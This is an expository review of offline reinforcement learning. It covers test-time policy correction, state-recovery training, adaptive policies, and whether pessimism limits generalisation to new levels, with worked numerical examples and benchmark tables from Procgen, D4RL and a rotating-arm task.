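The gradient ∇ₐQ(s, a) is the direction in which the learned value rises fastest, and β sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy outputs 0.4 in an unfamiliar state, where the learned value is −(a − 0.7)², which peaks at 0.7. The gradient at 0.4 is 0.6, so with β = 0.3 the agent takes the action 0.58. If the network had extrapolated in a straight line with a slope of 2, the action would have been 1, the edge of the permitted range, regardless of where the true peak was.

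Park and colleagues also tried test-time training, which changes the policy itself. As the agent meets new states, training shifts the policy towards actions with higher learned value and penalises departures from the original policy. The value function stays frozen, and the agent uses no rewards from the live environment. Both methods beat plain implicit Q-learning on many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. But the best β ranged from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 on exploratory robot data, and finding it requires live trials. Test-time training also continued until the policy had received two to four times as many updates as in the offline phase.

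Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, look several steps ahead before each action. Their agent needs a model of the environment, which it learns from the same log, and then repeats four steps:

1. From the current state, it simulates many short futures in which the policy chooses the actions.
2. It adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the last simulated state.
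3. It adjusts the policy's parameters to increase this total.
4. It takes the adjusted policy's action and moves on to the next real state.

Adjusting the policy at test time raised the average score from 93.9 to 98.5 on 15 D4RL robot datasets and from 77.6 to 85.1 on six mazes. The score on the hardest maze rose from 51 to 66, but with a standard deviation of about 30 across training runs. The original policy takes about 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action, while the adjusted policy takes nearly 200, or about five decisions per second. A faster model kept much of the gain on the robot datasets. On the Hopper robot, where a fall ends the episode, larger or more frequent adjustments could amplify errors in the model and the value function.

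Other recent methods improve the policy only at test time. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training only teaches the policy to imitate the data. The policy is a flow model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small changes. During evaluation, the value gradient steers those changes. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes choosing among actions that the data support. It argues that training a policy on the value function amplifies errors in the values and forces a compromise between high values and staying near the data.

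Choosing only among actions proposed by an imitation model limits the harm from wrong value estimates, but it cannot find an action that the model never proposes. In an unseen state, the imitation model is also extrapolating, so its proposals may all be poor.

### Training the policy to return to the data

State correction teaches the policy how to get back to familiar states. The method of Mao and colleagues does this during offline training:

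1. Train a model on the log to predict the next state from a state and an action.
2. Take a recorded transition from s to s′ and add random noise to s, which gives a nearby state ŝ that may not be in the log.
3. Let the policy choose an action in ŝ, and use the model to predict where it leads.
4. Penalise the squared distance between the predicted state and s′.

Suppose a robot on a line moved from 0 to 0.5 in the log, and the noise shifts its starting point to 0.2. If the policy repeats the recorded move of +0.5, the robot ends at 0.7, still 0.2 off course. The penalty trains the policy to move +0.3 instead, which brings the robot back to 0.5.

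Returning to just any recorded state would be a poor goal if many of them are bad. Mao and colleagues therefore weight each penalty by exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))), so transitions that lead to better states count more. The full training objective combines this penalty with the usual aim of choosing high-value actions. They also prove that applying the penalty to the recorded states themselves favours policies that take only recorded actions. In their tests, this kept the value estimates from growing without limit.

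With the same settings on every dataset, Mao and colleagues' method scored a total of 810 on 12 robot datasets, against 735 for the best of eight other methods. On six mazes it scored 411, against 392 for implicit Q-learning. They also disturbed the robots during evaluation by adding noise to their actions for up to 40 steps. Their method scored higher than the others at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less than theirs.

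In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) train an inverse model instead of predicting the next state. The model takes two states and outputs an action that leads from one to the other. Its training data include recorded transitions augmented with noise in the first state, and the policy learns to match the model's output. The recorded action is only approximately right for the shifted state, so the noise has to be small.

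The experiments tested recovery by knocking simulated robots off course with random actions. The table shows how much of its normal score each method lost after 20 of these actions. The middle column shows results for an earlier correction method that predicts next states.

| Robot | Conservative Q-learning | Earlier state correction | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 32.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
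| Walker | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% |
| Hopper | 51.0% | 20.9% | 6.2% |

A variant that changed the value function instead of the policy lost 19.5 per cent on the cheetah, so the result depends on how the recovery is built into training. The normal scores are also hard to reproduce. On one Hopper dataset, Jiang and colleagues report 96.7 for the inverse-model method, but Mao and colleagues report 42.1.

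Correction methods work when the unfamiliar state is close to a recorded one and some action leads back. A robot that has already fallen over may have no such action. In *Amidar*, filled line segments stay filled, so an agent that has reached a new board cannot go back to a recorded one. Small random noise imitates a shove reasonably well, but adding it to an image usually produces a blurred picture, not a new situation in a game. Mao and colleagues developed their method mainly for continuous control and note that discrete tasks would need a different kind of disturbance.

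### Policies that adapt during the episode

An agent that cannot return to familiar states may still learn about the new ones while it acts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines and 100 plays. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the log contains only plays of A. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays A and earns 50 on average, whatever B pays.

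Suppose B pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two are equally likely. An adaptive agent plays B ten times and then keeps the better machine. If B is good, the agent earns about 90. If B is bad, it earns about 1 from the ten tries and 45 from 90 plays on the other machine. Its average is about 68, ignoring the small chance that ten tries point to the wrong machine. The agent must remember earlier results because the state never changes. A single win on B raises the probability that B is the good machine from 0.5 to 0.9, by Bayes' rule.

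The advantage of trying B disappears if the agent has only one play, if B is probably worse, or if a loss is irreversible. With one play, B is worth 0.5 on average, the same as A.

Ni and colleagues apply the same principle to larger tasks. They train 100 models of the environment on the recorded data. The models' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so each model represents a possible version of the real environment. For each simulated episode, the method picks one model at random and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy receives the whole history but not the choice of model, so it learns to infer which version it is in. Simulation stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

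This method does not penalise unrecorded actions, so overestimation is a risk again. Ni and colleagues limit it by running long simulations, often of 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a target that adds up 256 steps of simulated rewards gives the final value estimate a weight of only 0.99²⁵⁶, or 8 per cent. When simulations were stopped earlier, once disagreement passed the level that 90 per cent of the data stay below, the average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

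| Tasks | Adaptive method | Best pessimistic method compared | Adaptive method without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 83.6 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 73.3 | 66.8 |

The second benchmark, NeoRL, uses similar robots but narrower data. Memory raised scores on one set of tasks and slightly lowered them on the other, so evidence that adaptation itself raises scores is mixed. On D4RL's maze tasks, the method averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On one Hopper dataset, adding a small penalty for uncertainty raised the method's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

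These benchmarks may understate the value of adapting because, as *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, they rarely test whether a policy improves through interaction. This position paper argues that when a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to remember what has happened, try uncertain actions, and correct mistakes. It warns that strong pessimism gives some useful actions almost no probability, which makes them hard to rediscover later. It proposes scoring agents over several consecutive episodes, both in environments that match the data and in others that differ from it.

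The paper accepts that some pessimism may still be necessary and that overestimation is a major unsolved problem without the penalty. It also accepts the case for caution in high-stakes settings such as medicine, where an agent that tries an unfamiliar treatment to learn its effect experiments on a patient.

### Is generalisation at test time the main bottleneck?

The strongest support for this claim comes from the 2024 study, in which two behaviour clones had the same validation error but very different scores. Chen and colleagues, experimenting with learned models, also attributed much of the gap between active and passive agents to unseen states. The success of nudging is further evidence, since it shows that the value function can contain useful information about unfamiliar states even when the policy has not learned it.

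Nudging helps only if the learned values rise in the right direction in states missing from the log. If the values are wrong there, the agent needs better value learning, even though the failure first appears at test time. The evaluation error does not distinguish these cases.

The claim also depends on the algorithm. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. For an unconstrained agent trained on narrow data, such as the passive Atari agents, errors at recorded states may still be a large part of the problem.

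The billion-transition study is the main evidence that value learning can be the obstacle. Its data had broad coverage and its policies were more flexible than those in the 2024 study, but standard methods still failed, and longer targets helped. Park and colleagues present this as complementary to their 2024 results, because the newer study tests what happens once the earlier bottlenecks are removed.

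Splitting the policy in two helped even a behaviour clone, which has no value function, so value learning was not the only difficulty. A policy for a distant goal has to encode the layout of the whole maze, while one for a nearby goal needs only local information. Long tasks therefore make both the values and the policy harder to learn.

*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) reflects the same division. It describes value learning as a key bottleneck for long and complex tasks, but also notes recent evidence that policy extraction often decides the final score. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the task by learning from fixed-length stretches can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. For example, if two corridors look the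 same for three steps and only one leads to a reward at the fifth step, three-step stretches scored on their own cannot show which corridor to take.

On present evidence, test-time generalisation is often the main limit for constrained methods on continuous-control tasks of moderate length, especially with narrow data. Value learning becomes a larger obstacle as tasks get longer. Random transitions could shift this balance either way, because they make generalisation more important but also make values harder to learn. Both of Park and colleagues' studies used simulated tasks with deterministic dynamics, so they do not show which effect is larger.

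## New levels, and whether pessimism stops agents generalising to them

A robot knocked off its path in the maze it trained in can often get back to states that the dataset covers. Other tasks start each episode with a new level or written instruction, which is the strongest form of a random starting condition, and the agent may never meet a recorded state.

### Contextual Markov decision processes

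The standard model for such tasks is the contextual Markov decision process, a family of Markov decision processes that share their states and actions, with one for each context c, such as a level or an instruction. The context can affect the starting state, the transition probabilities and the rewards. The agent needs one policy with a high average return over contexts:

J(π) = E_c[expected return of π in context c]

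To test zero-shot generalisation, experimenters split the contexts into non-overlapping training and test sets. The log contains only training contexts. The agent then plays the test contexts without further learning, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its training and test scores. Both sets usually come from the same distribution, so the test levels are new but of the same kind.

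A no-op start is a much weaker change than a new level, because the layout and rules stay the same and the agent can rejoin a recorded trajectory a few steps later. The log has no trajectories from a new level, so if the level counts as part of the state, the concentrability coefficient on test levels is infinite, even when the log covers every training level perfectly. For example, an agent trained on a complete log from a three-cell column with its reward at the bottom learns to move down, which earns nothing in a column with its reward at the top.

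How much better an agent could do depends on what it observes. If every cell contained an arrow pointing to the reward, an agent trained on enough columns of both kinds could learn to follow the arrow. If nothing distinguished the two kinds of column, no memoryless policy could do well in both.

### Behaviour cloning wins on new levels

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this kind of test. Most of the benchmark uses Procgen's 16 two-dimensional games, which generate each level from a numbered seed. A game's levels differ in layout, appearance and moving objects, but their rewards follow the same rules. The researchers used 200 levels of each game for training, 50 for choosing settings, and the rest for testing.

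The data came from an online agent trained for 25 million steps on the training levels with PPO, a common online algorithm. The expert dataset contained a million transitions of this agent's play. A second dataset mixed expert play with play from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as much.

They trained six kinds of agent on these logs: behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, the restricted-action method of Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, Decision Transformer, and a transformer that clones behaviour without using returns. Behaviour cloning had the highest average score on both training and new levels. Every offline method scored lower on new levels than the online agent that supplied the data. The table shows returns for five of the games with expert data, averaged over five training runs.

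| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | Conservative Q-learning, training | Conservative Q-learning, new | Implicit Q-learning, training | Implicit Q-learning, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miner* | 12.4 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| *Heist* | 7.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| *Climber* | 8.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| *Bossfight* | 7.2 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
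| *Starpilot* | 20.9 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 22.9 |

On new levels, behaviour cloning beat all three methods based on Q-learning in 12 of the 16 games. The exceptions were *Bigfish*, *Bossfight*, *Fruitbot* and *Starpilot*, and they were the same with the mixed data. The mixed-data result is more surprising, because offline reinforcement learning usually beats cloning when a log from a single environment contains poor play.

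To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested agents on a single level. With expert data, most methods matched the online agent in most games. With mixed data, offline reinforcement learning did as well as cloning or better in most games. The algorithms therefore worked, but they struggled when one agent had to learn from many levels at once. In *Chaser*, however, most offline methods fell short even on one level. Its enemies move unpredictably, and the researchers expect such games to need much more data.

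The benchmark also includes WebShop, a simulated shopping site with more than a million products. The agent reads an instruction, such as one for a blue electric foot grinder under 50 dollars, and clicks through pages to find and buy a match. The log holds human demonstrations for 398 training instructions, and the test uses 500 new ones. Behaviour cloning again had a higher average score than conservative Q-learning and the restricted-action method, on both the training instructions and the new ones. However, the log contains only about 3,700 transitions, and all three methods overfitted when trained for longer.

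### More levels or more data from each

Mediratta and colleagues then raised the number of training levels in the Procgen log from 200 to 100,000 while keeping its size at 1 million transitions. Scores on new levels rose significantly for all methods, while scores on training levels barely changed. When they instead kept the 200 levels and increased the log from 1 million to 10 million expert transitions, scores on both training and new levels rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

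In the first experiment, the researchers trained a new online agent on each larger set of levels, so the demonstrator changed along with the log. An agent that has practised on 100,000 levels has to rely on features that work in nearly all of them. Copying its play may generalise better than copying an agent that has memorised 200 levels, so some of the gain may come from a better demonstrator.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem because each task's data came from a separate online run. The study covers teams of agents in four environments, with tasks that differ in features such as the number of agents or the size of the map. Training on five to ten tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on held-out tasks by 5.4 in a simulated warehouse, 3.2 in a combat game, 2.9 in a wiring puzzle and 1.3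 in a foraging game. The multipliers are large partly because agents trained on a single task did poorly on the held-out tasks.

The same study proves a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for a new task:

shortfall ≤ training error + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

L is the fastest rate at which any policy's return can change as the task changes. The bound is the sum of three limits. The new task's best policy can lose at most L × distance in return when it is run on the nearest training task instead. On that training task, it can beat the trained policy by at most the training error. The trained policy can lose at most L × distance when it is run on the new task. With L = 1, a training error of 0.05 and a nearest training task 0.3 away, the bound is 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.65. Adding a training task only 0.1 away lowers it to 0.25, whereas more data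 from the old tasks can lower it by at most 0.05.

The researchers warn that their smoothness assumption may fail when tasks change abruptly. They suggest measuring the distance between two tasks by the largest difference in rewards and transitions over all states and actions. By this measure, two mazes that differ by a single wall are about as far apart as two mazes can be, which makes the bound useless. Many Procgen levels differ in this way.

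Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without a distance between tasks. Their method makes a separate pessimistic value estimate for each training level, then picks the single policy with the highest average estimate. With n levels, that policy falls short of the best single policy by at most roughly

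√(log N / n) + average penalty along the best policy's path

where N measures the size of the policy class. The first term is like the error of a supervised learner with n examples, and only more levels can reduce it. The second measures how well each level's log covers the best policy. If the behaviour policies explore every level well, it shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of episodes per level.

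This bound agrees with the small gain from extra data on the same 200 levels, but not with the benefit of spreading a fixed amount of data very thinly across many levels. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 episodes is 0.07 + 0.14 with 200 levels and 50 episodes each, but 0.01 + 1 with 10,000 levels and one episode each. Procgen agents improved even when the data covered 100,000 levels, with an average of only ten transitions per level. A neural network can pool experience from similar levels, while the method of Wang and colleagues keeps a separate estimate for each.

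### Is pessimism to blame?

Mediratta and colleagues believe that offline reinforcement learning performed worse than behavioural cloning because it is risk-averse. It avoids actions missing from the dataset, so it may choose poor actions in an unfamiliar level. A cloned policy has no such restriction and can copy the action from the most similar training state.

They did not test this by varying the amount of pessimism, and their scores point to another problem. Behaviour cloning also beat all three methods based on Q-learning on the training levels in 12 of 16 games. In *Climber*, conservative Q-learning scored 1.9 on its training levels, against 8.3 for cloning, so pessimism about unfamiliar levels cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers note that algorithms tested on Procgen usually underfit the training levels rather than overfit them.

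The tuning results also fit poorly with the idea that pessimism stops agents generalising. Mediratta and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.5, 1, 4 and 8 for conservative Q-learning and chose 4 based on scores on training and validation levels. If the weakest penalty, 0.5, had been clearly better on new levels, they would probably have chosen it, although scores on training levels also influenced the choice.

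Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on merging logs from levels that the agent cannot tell apart. In their example, each episode lasts one step and is equally likely to take place in level V or level W.

| Action | Reward in V | Share of V's data | Reward in W | Share of W's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | Almost all | −1 | None |
| Middle | 0 | A little | 1 | None |
| Down | −1 | None | 1 | All |

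In the merged log, up and down always earned 1 and middle always earned 0. Q-learning therefore chooses up or down, which average 0 over the two levels, while the best single choice, middle, averages 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that a merged log without level labels always looks like a log from one averaged environment.

They suggest that this is why cloning did better on Procgen. But a clone would do no better in their own example, because it would go up about half the time and down the other half, and also average about 0. In Procgen, the screen also shows at least part of the level, so the agent has some of the information that is missing from this example.

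In their method, pessimism helps generalisation because it makes the value estimate for each level reliable before the agent averages them. A 2022 paper by Lyu and colleagues argued instead for keeping pessimism as mild as learning allows. That argument is about actions beyond the data within a single environment, as in the exploratory datasets where a cloning term held TD3 back, and whether mild pessimism also helps on new levels is a separate question.

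### The rotating arm

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue in *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) that the pattern of pessimism across levels matters more than its amount. Their main example is a robot arm with two joints, a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the agent applies torque to both joints to bring the hand to the circle's centre. The context is the shoulder's position on the circle. Training uses four positions, a quarter turn apart, and testing uses any position.

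Turning the whole scene does not change which torques are right or how much they are worth. If s′ is the state s after such a turn, then

Q\*(s′, a) = Q\*(s, a)

for every action a, where Q\* is the value under the best policy. The agent can therefore generalise perfectly by learning that the angle is irrelevant, but the training levels show this only for quarter turns.

To study pessimism on its own, Weltevrede and colleagues leave out offline learning and train a network to reproduce ready-made target values for the states that the best policy visits at the training angles. All targets lie at or below the true values, and the level of pessimism η is the largest shortfall. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

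**Agents can generalise under pessimism of any strength.** The first theorem assumes an infinitely wide, fully trained network. The targets must be the same for a state and its quarter-turned copies, and the best action must still have the highest target by at least a certain margin. Under these conditions, the agent plays perfectly at every test angle with high probability, however large the pessimism strength η is.

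The proof compares one network with the average of infinitely many. That average treats quarter turns exactly alike. At an angle in between, its output can change only by an amount that depends on the distance to the nearest quarter turn. A single network is probably close to the average. Suppose these two errors add up to at most 0.2 for each action, and the best action leads by 0.5. Even if the best action's value falls by 0.2 and a wrong action's value rises by 0.2, the best action still leads by 0.1.

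The published proof has a gap where it removes η from the bound. The error grows with the absolute size of the targets, and the proof replaces this with the size of the true values on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. A lower value can still be larger in absolute terms, as −9 is compared with 1, so the step is safe only while targets do not fall far below zero. With stronger pessimism, the conclusion can still hold if the best action's lead grows faster than the error, which is possible when only wrong actions lose value.

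**Milder but lopsided pessimism can fail.** The second theorem is that in some tasks, lopsided targets give perfect play at the training angles and poor play elsewhere, while far more pessimistic but even targets succeed everywhere. The counterexample has three actions. "Stop" ends the episode with a reward of 1. A and B do nothing, and the agent can try again at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values of Stop, A and B are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. The table uses η = 1.

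| Angle | Stop | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 45°, if the network continues the pattern | 1 | 0.4 | 1.11 |

If we plot the value of A against the value of B, the four training angles give the corners of a square. A network that learns a smooth rotation moves the values along the circle through those corners, and between corners the circle lies outside the square. At 45°, the network's value for B is 0.9 + 0.21η, which is 1.11 when η = 1. This is too high, although none of the training targets were. The agent picks B, nothing happens, and it picks B again until the episode ends.

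"Mild" here only means milder than the alternative, since in this example B overtakes stop only if η exceeds about 0.48, nearly half the largest possible return. The failure also depends on how the network interpolates between the targets at 0° and 90°. A straight line would give 0.4 and 0.9 at 45°, and the agent would stop correctly. The proof that a wide network follows the circle closely enough has the same gap as the first proof.

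### How uneven coverage makes pessimism lopsided

In practice, an offline learner has to estimate its own targets. It is pessimistic wherever its dataset has little data, so if the dataset covers similar levels unevenly, the learner applies different penalties to choices it should treat the same way.

Suppose that rewards are deterministic and that at every angle the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.5. Suppose also that the learner subtracts 1/√n from the value of an action recorded n times. The logs at the three angles come from different behaviour policies.

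| Angle | Tries, right | Tries, wrong | Learned value, right | Learned value, wrong | Lead of the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 100 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 180° | 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The learner chooses correctly at all three angles. But its values vary as if the angle mattered, and a network trained on them may learn that it does. Near 180°, errors of 0.05 in each value are enough to reverse the choice.

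Now suppose the log has one try of each action at each angle. Every penalty is 1, so the learned values are 0 and −0.5 everywhere. The average penalty is about three times as large as before, but the right action leads by 0.5 at every angle, and reversing the choice would take errors of 0.25 in each value. A tiny log that covers the actions evenly can therefore be better for generalising than a larger, uneven one, if single tries are reliable.

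### What happened with ordinary networks

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the theorems on the rotating arm with an ordinary network with three hidden layers. The exact best values are unknown, so they trained a deep Q-network at one angle and copied its values to the other three. For even pessimism, they lowered the value of every action except the best by η. For lopsided pessimism, they lowered the values of all the wrong actions by 0.01 and rotated the values of two of them from angle to angle, as in the counterexample. The table shows average returns over 50 training runs, where a perfect score is about 1. The new angles are 100 angles chosen at random.

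| η | Even, training angles | Even, new angles | Lopsided, training angles | Lopsided, new angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Increasing pessimism improved generalisation up to η = 1, and even pessimism ten times as large as the maximum return did no harm. Lopsided pessimism made generalisation steadily worse. In the last row, the lopsided agent also failed at the training angles, so its result of 0.23 is partly due to a failure to fit the targets.

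The even case makes pessimism look better than it is, because the experimenters knew the best action and lowered the values of all the others. This widens the best action's lead, which makes it easier to recognise at a new angle. A real offline learner lowers the values of actions missing from its dataset, and the best action may be one of them.

### Data augmentation

If the dataset lacks rotational symmetry, experimenters can impose it. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the recorded data, in this case with the scene rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Most earlier work in offline reinforcement learning trained on the enlarged dataset. Weltevrede and colleagues argue for a consistency loss instead. The agent trains on the original data as usual, and an extra term penalises any difference between the policy's output for a state and its output for a rotated copy. This pulls the two outputs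 together whether or not they are accurate, which fits the claim that consistency across rotations matters more than accuracy.

The comparison used logs of ten episodes, all from a single angle. The expert log contains only good play, the poor log comes from an agent that acted at random 60 per cent of the time, and the mixed log is half of each. Scores are average returns at new angles over 20 training runs.

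| Algorithm and log | No augmentation | Turned copies as extra data | Consistency loss on a hidden layer | Consistency loss on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Implicit Q-learning, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Q-learning, poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Conservative Q-learning, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
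| Conservative Q-learning, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Conservative Q-learning, poor | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Any augmentation was much better than none. With implicit Q-learning, the consistency loss on the output was clearly best on mixed and poor data. With conservative Q-learning, it was best only on expert data, and on poor data it lowered the average score at the training angle from 1.0 to 0.85.

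Augmentation helped implicit Q-learning only when applied to the policy. Augmenting just the value functions left scores between 0.30 and 0.55, because the policy still learned only from the original states. This resembles Park and colleagues' finding that a good value function is of little use if policy extraction does not transfer its information to the policy.

These runs show that teaching an agent a known symmetry helps it at new angles. They don't vary the amount of pessimism or include behaviour cloning, so they don't show that lopsided pessimism caused the failures without augmentation. A network trained on a log from one angle might fail at other angles even without pessimism, because little in the log would teach it to treat them alike.

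Rotation works because a rotated transition is as valid as the original, while other kinds of augmentation produce transitions that are only approximately valid. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) studies Mixup, which creates an artificial transition by blending the states, actions, rewards and next states of two recorded ones. The paper derives an error bound that grows with the distance between the blended transitions.

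Suppose the next state is the square of the current one. Averaging a transition from 0 to 0 with one from 2 to 4 gives an artificial transition from 1 to 2, although the true next state is 1. Averaging the transitions that start at 1 and 1.2 gives one from 1.1 to 1.22, and the true next state is 1.21. The starting states are ten times closer together in the second case, and the error is a hundred times smaller.

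Gao and colleagues blend each transition only with a neighbour, which is either the transition just before or after it in the same episode or the one with the most similar state anywhere in the dataset. They tested this on 12 D4RL robot datasets cut to a tenth of their size. The total score was 529.6 without augmentation, 383.4 with ordinary Mixup and about 620 with either kind of neighbour, but the same algorithm scored 849.9 on the full datasets. All tests used the environment that supplied the data. Blending neighbours fills gaps within the region the data covers, but it cannot create a new level.

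### From symmetric tasks to Atari games and robots

The theorems' assumption of infinite width is probably not the main obstacle, since an ordinary network showed the same pattern on the arm. Weltevrede and colleagues also report that, in their earlier work, lessons from the same symmetric setting held in environments without exact symmetry.

The assumption of perfect play at the training angles is harder to meet. On Procgen, the methods based on Q-learning often played badly on levels in their logs, so theorems about carrying good play over to new levels do not apply to them. The theorems also assume that the target values are already known. An offline agent has to learn its values by bootstrapping, which can spread an uneven penalty well beyond where the data were thin.

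Exact symmetries are rare outside simple physics. A robot on an open, flat floor has one, because turning the robot and its target together changes nothing. Stairs or walls break this symmetry unless they turn too. In *Pong*, flipping the screen from top to bottom gives a valid position but swaps the up and down actions. The first theorem requires each action to keep its value, so it does not cover this case as stated, although the same mathematics can handle swapped actions. In Procgen's *CoinRun*, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so mirrored copies of the log would teach the agent to run away from it. No rotation or reflection turns one *Miner* level into another with different rocks and diamonds.

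Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only work on tasks whose symmetries are known in advance, and that they tested it on only one task. In an Atari game with sticky actions, the agent encounters new states but no new levels, and few of those states are rotated or mirrored copies of recorded ones.

Chance can also make pessimism lopsided in a symmetric task. Suppose the behaviour policy treats two mirror-image states identically and takes a certain action with probability 0.1 on each of 100 visits to each state. It tries the action 10 times per state on average, but 7 tries in one and 13 in the other would be unremarkable. The penalties 1/√n are then 0.38 and 0.28, although the action has the same value in both states. With 100 times as many visits, a similarly likely split is 970 and 1,030 tries, and the penalties are almost equal at 0.032 and 0.031. More data from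 the same levels can therefore even out pessimism that is lopsided by chance, but it can't remove differences caused by behaviour policies that vary from level to level.
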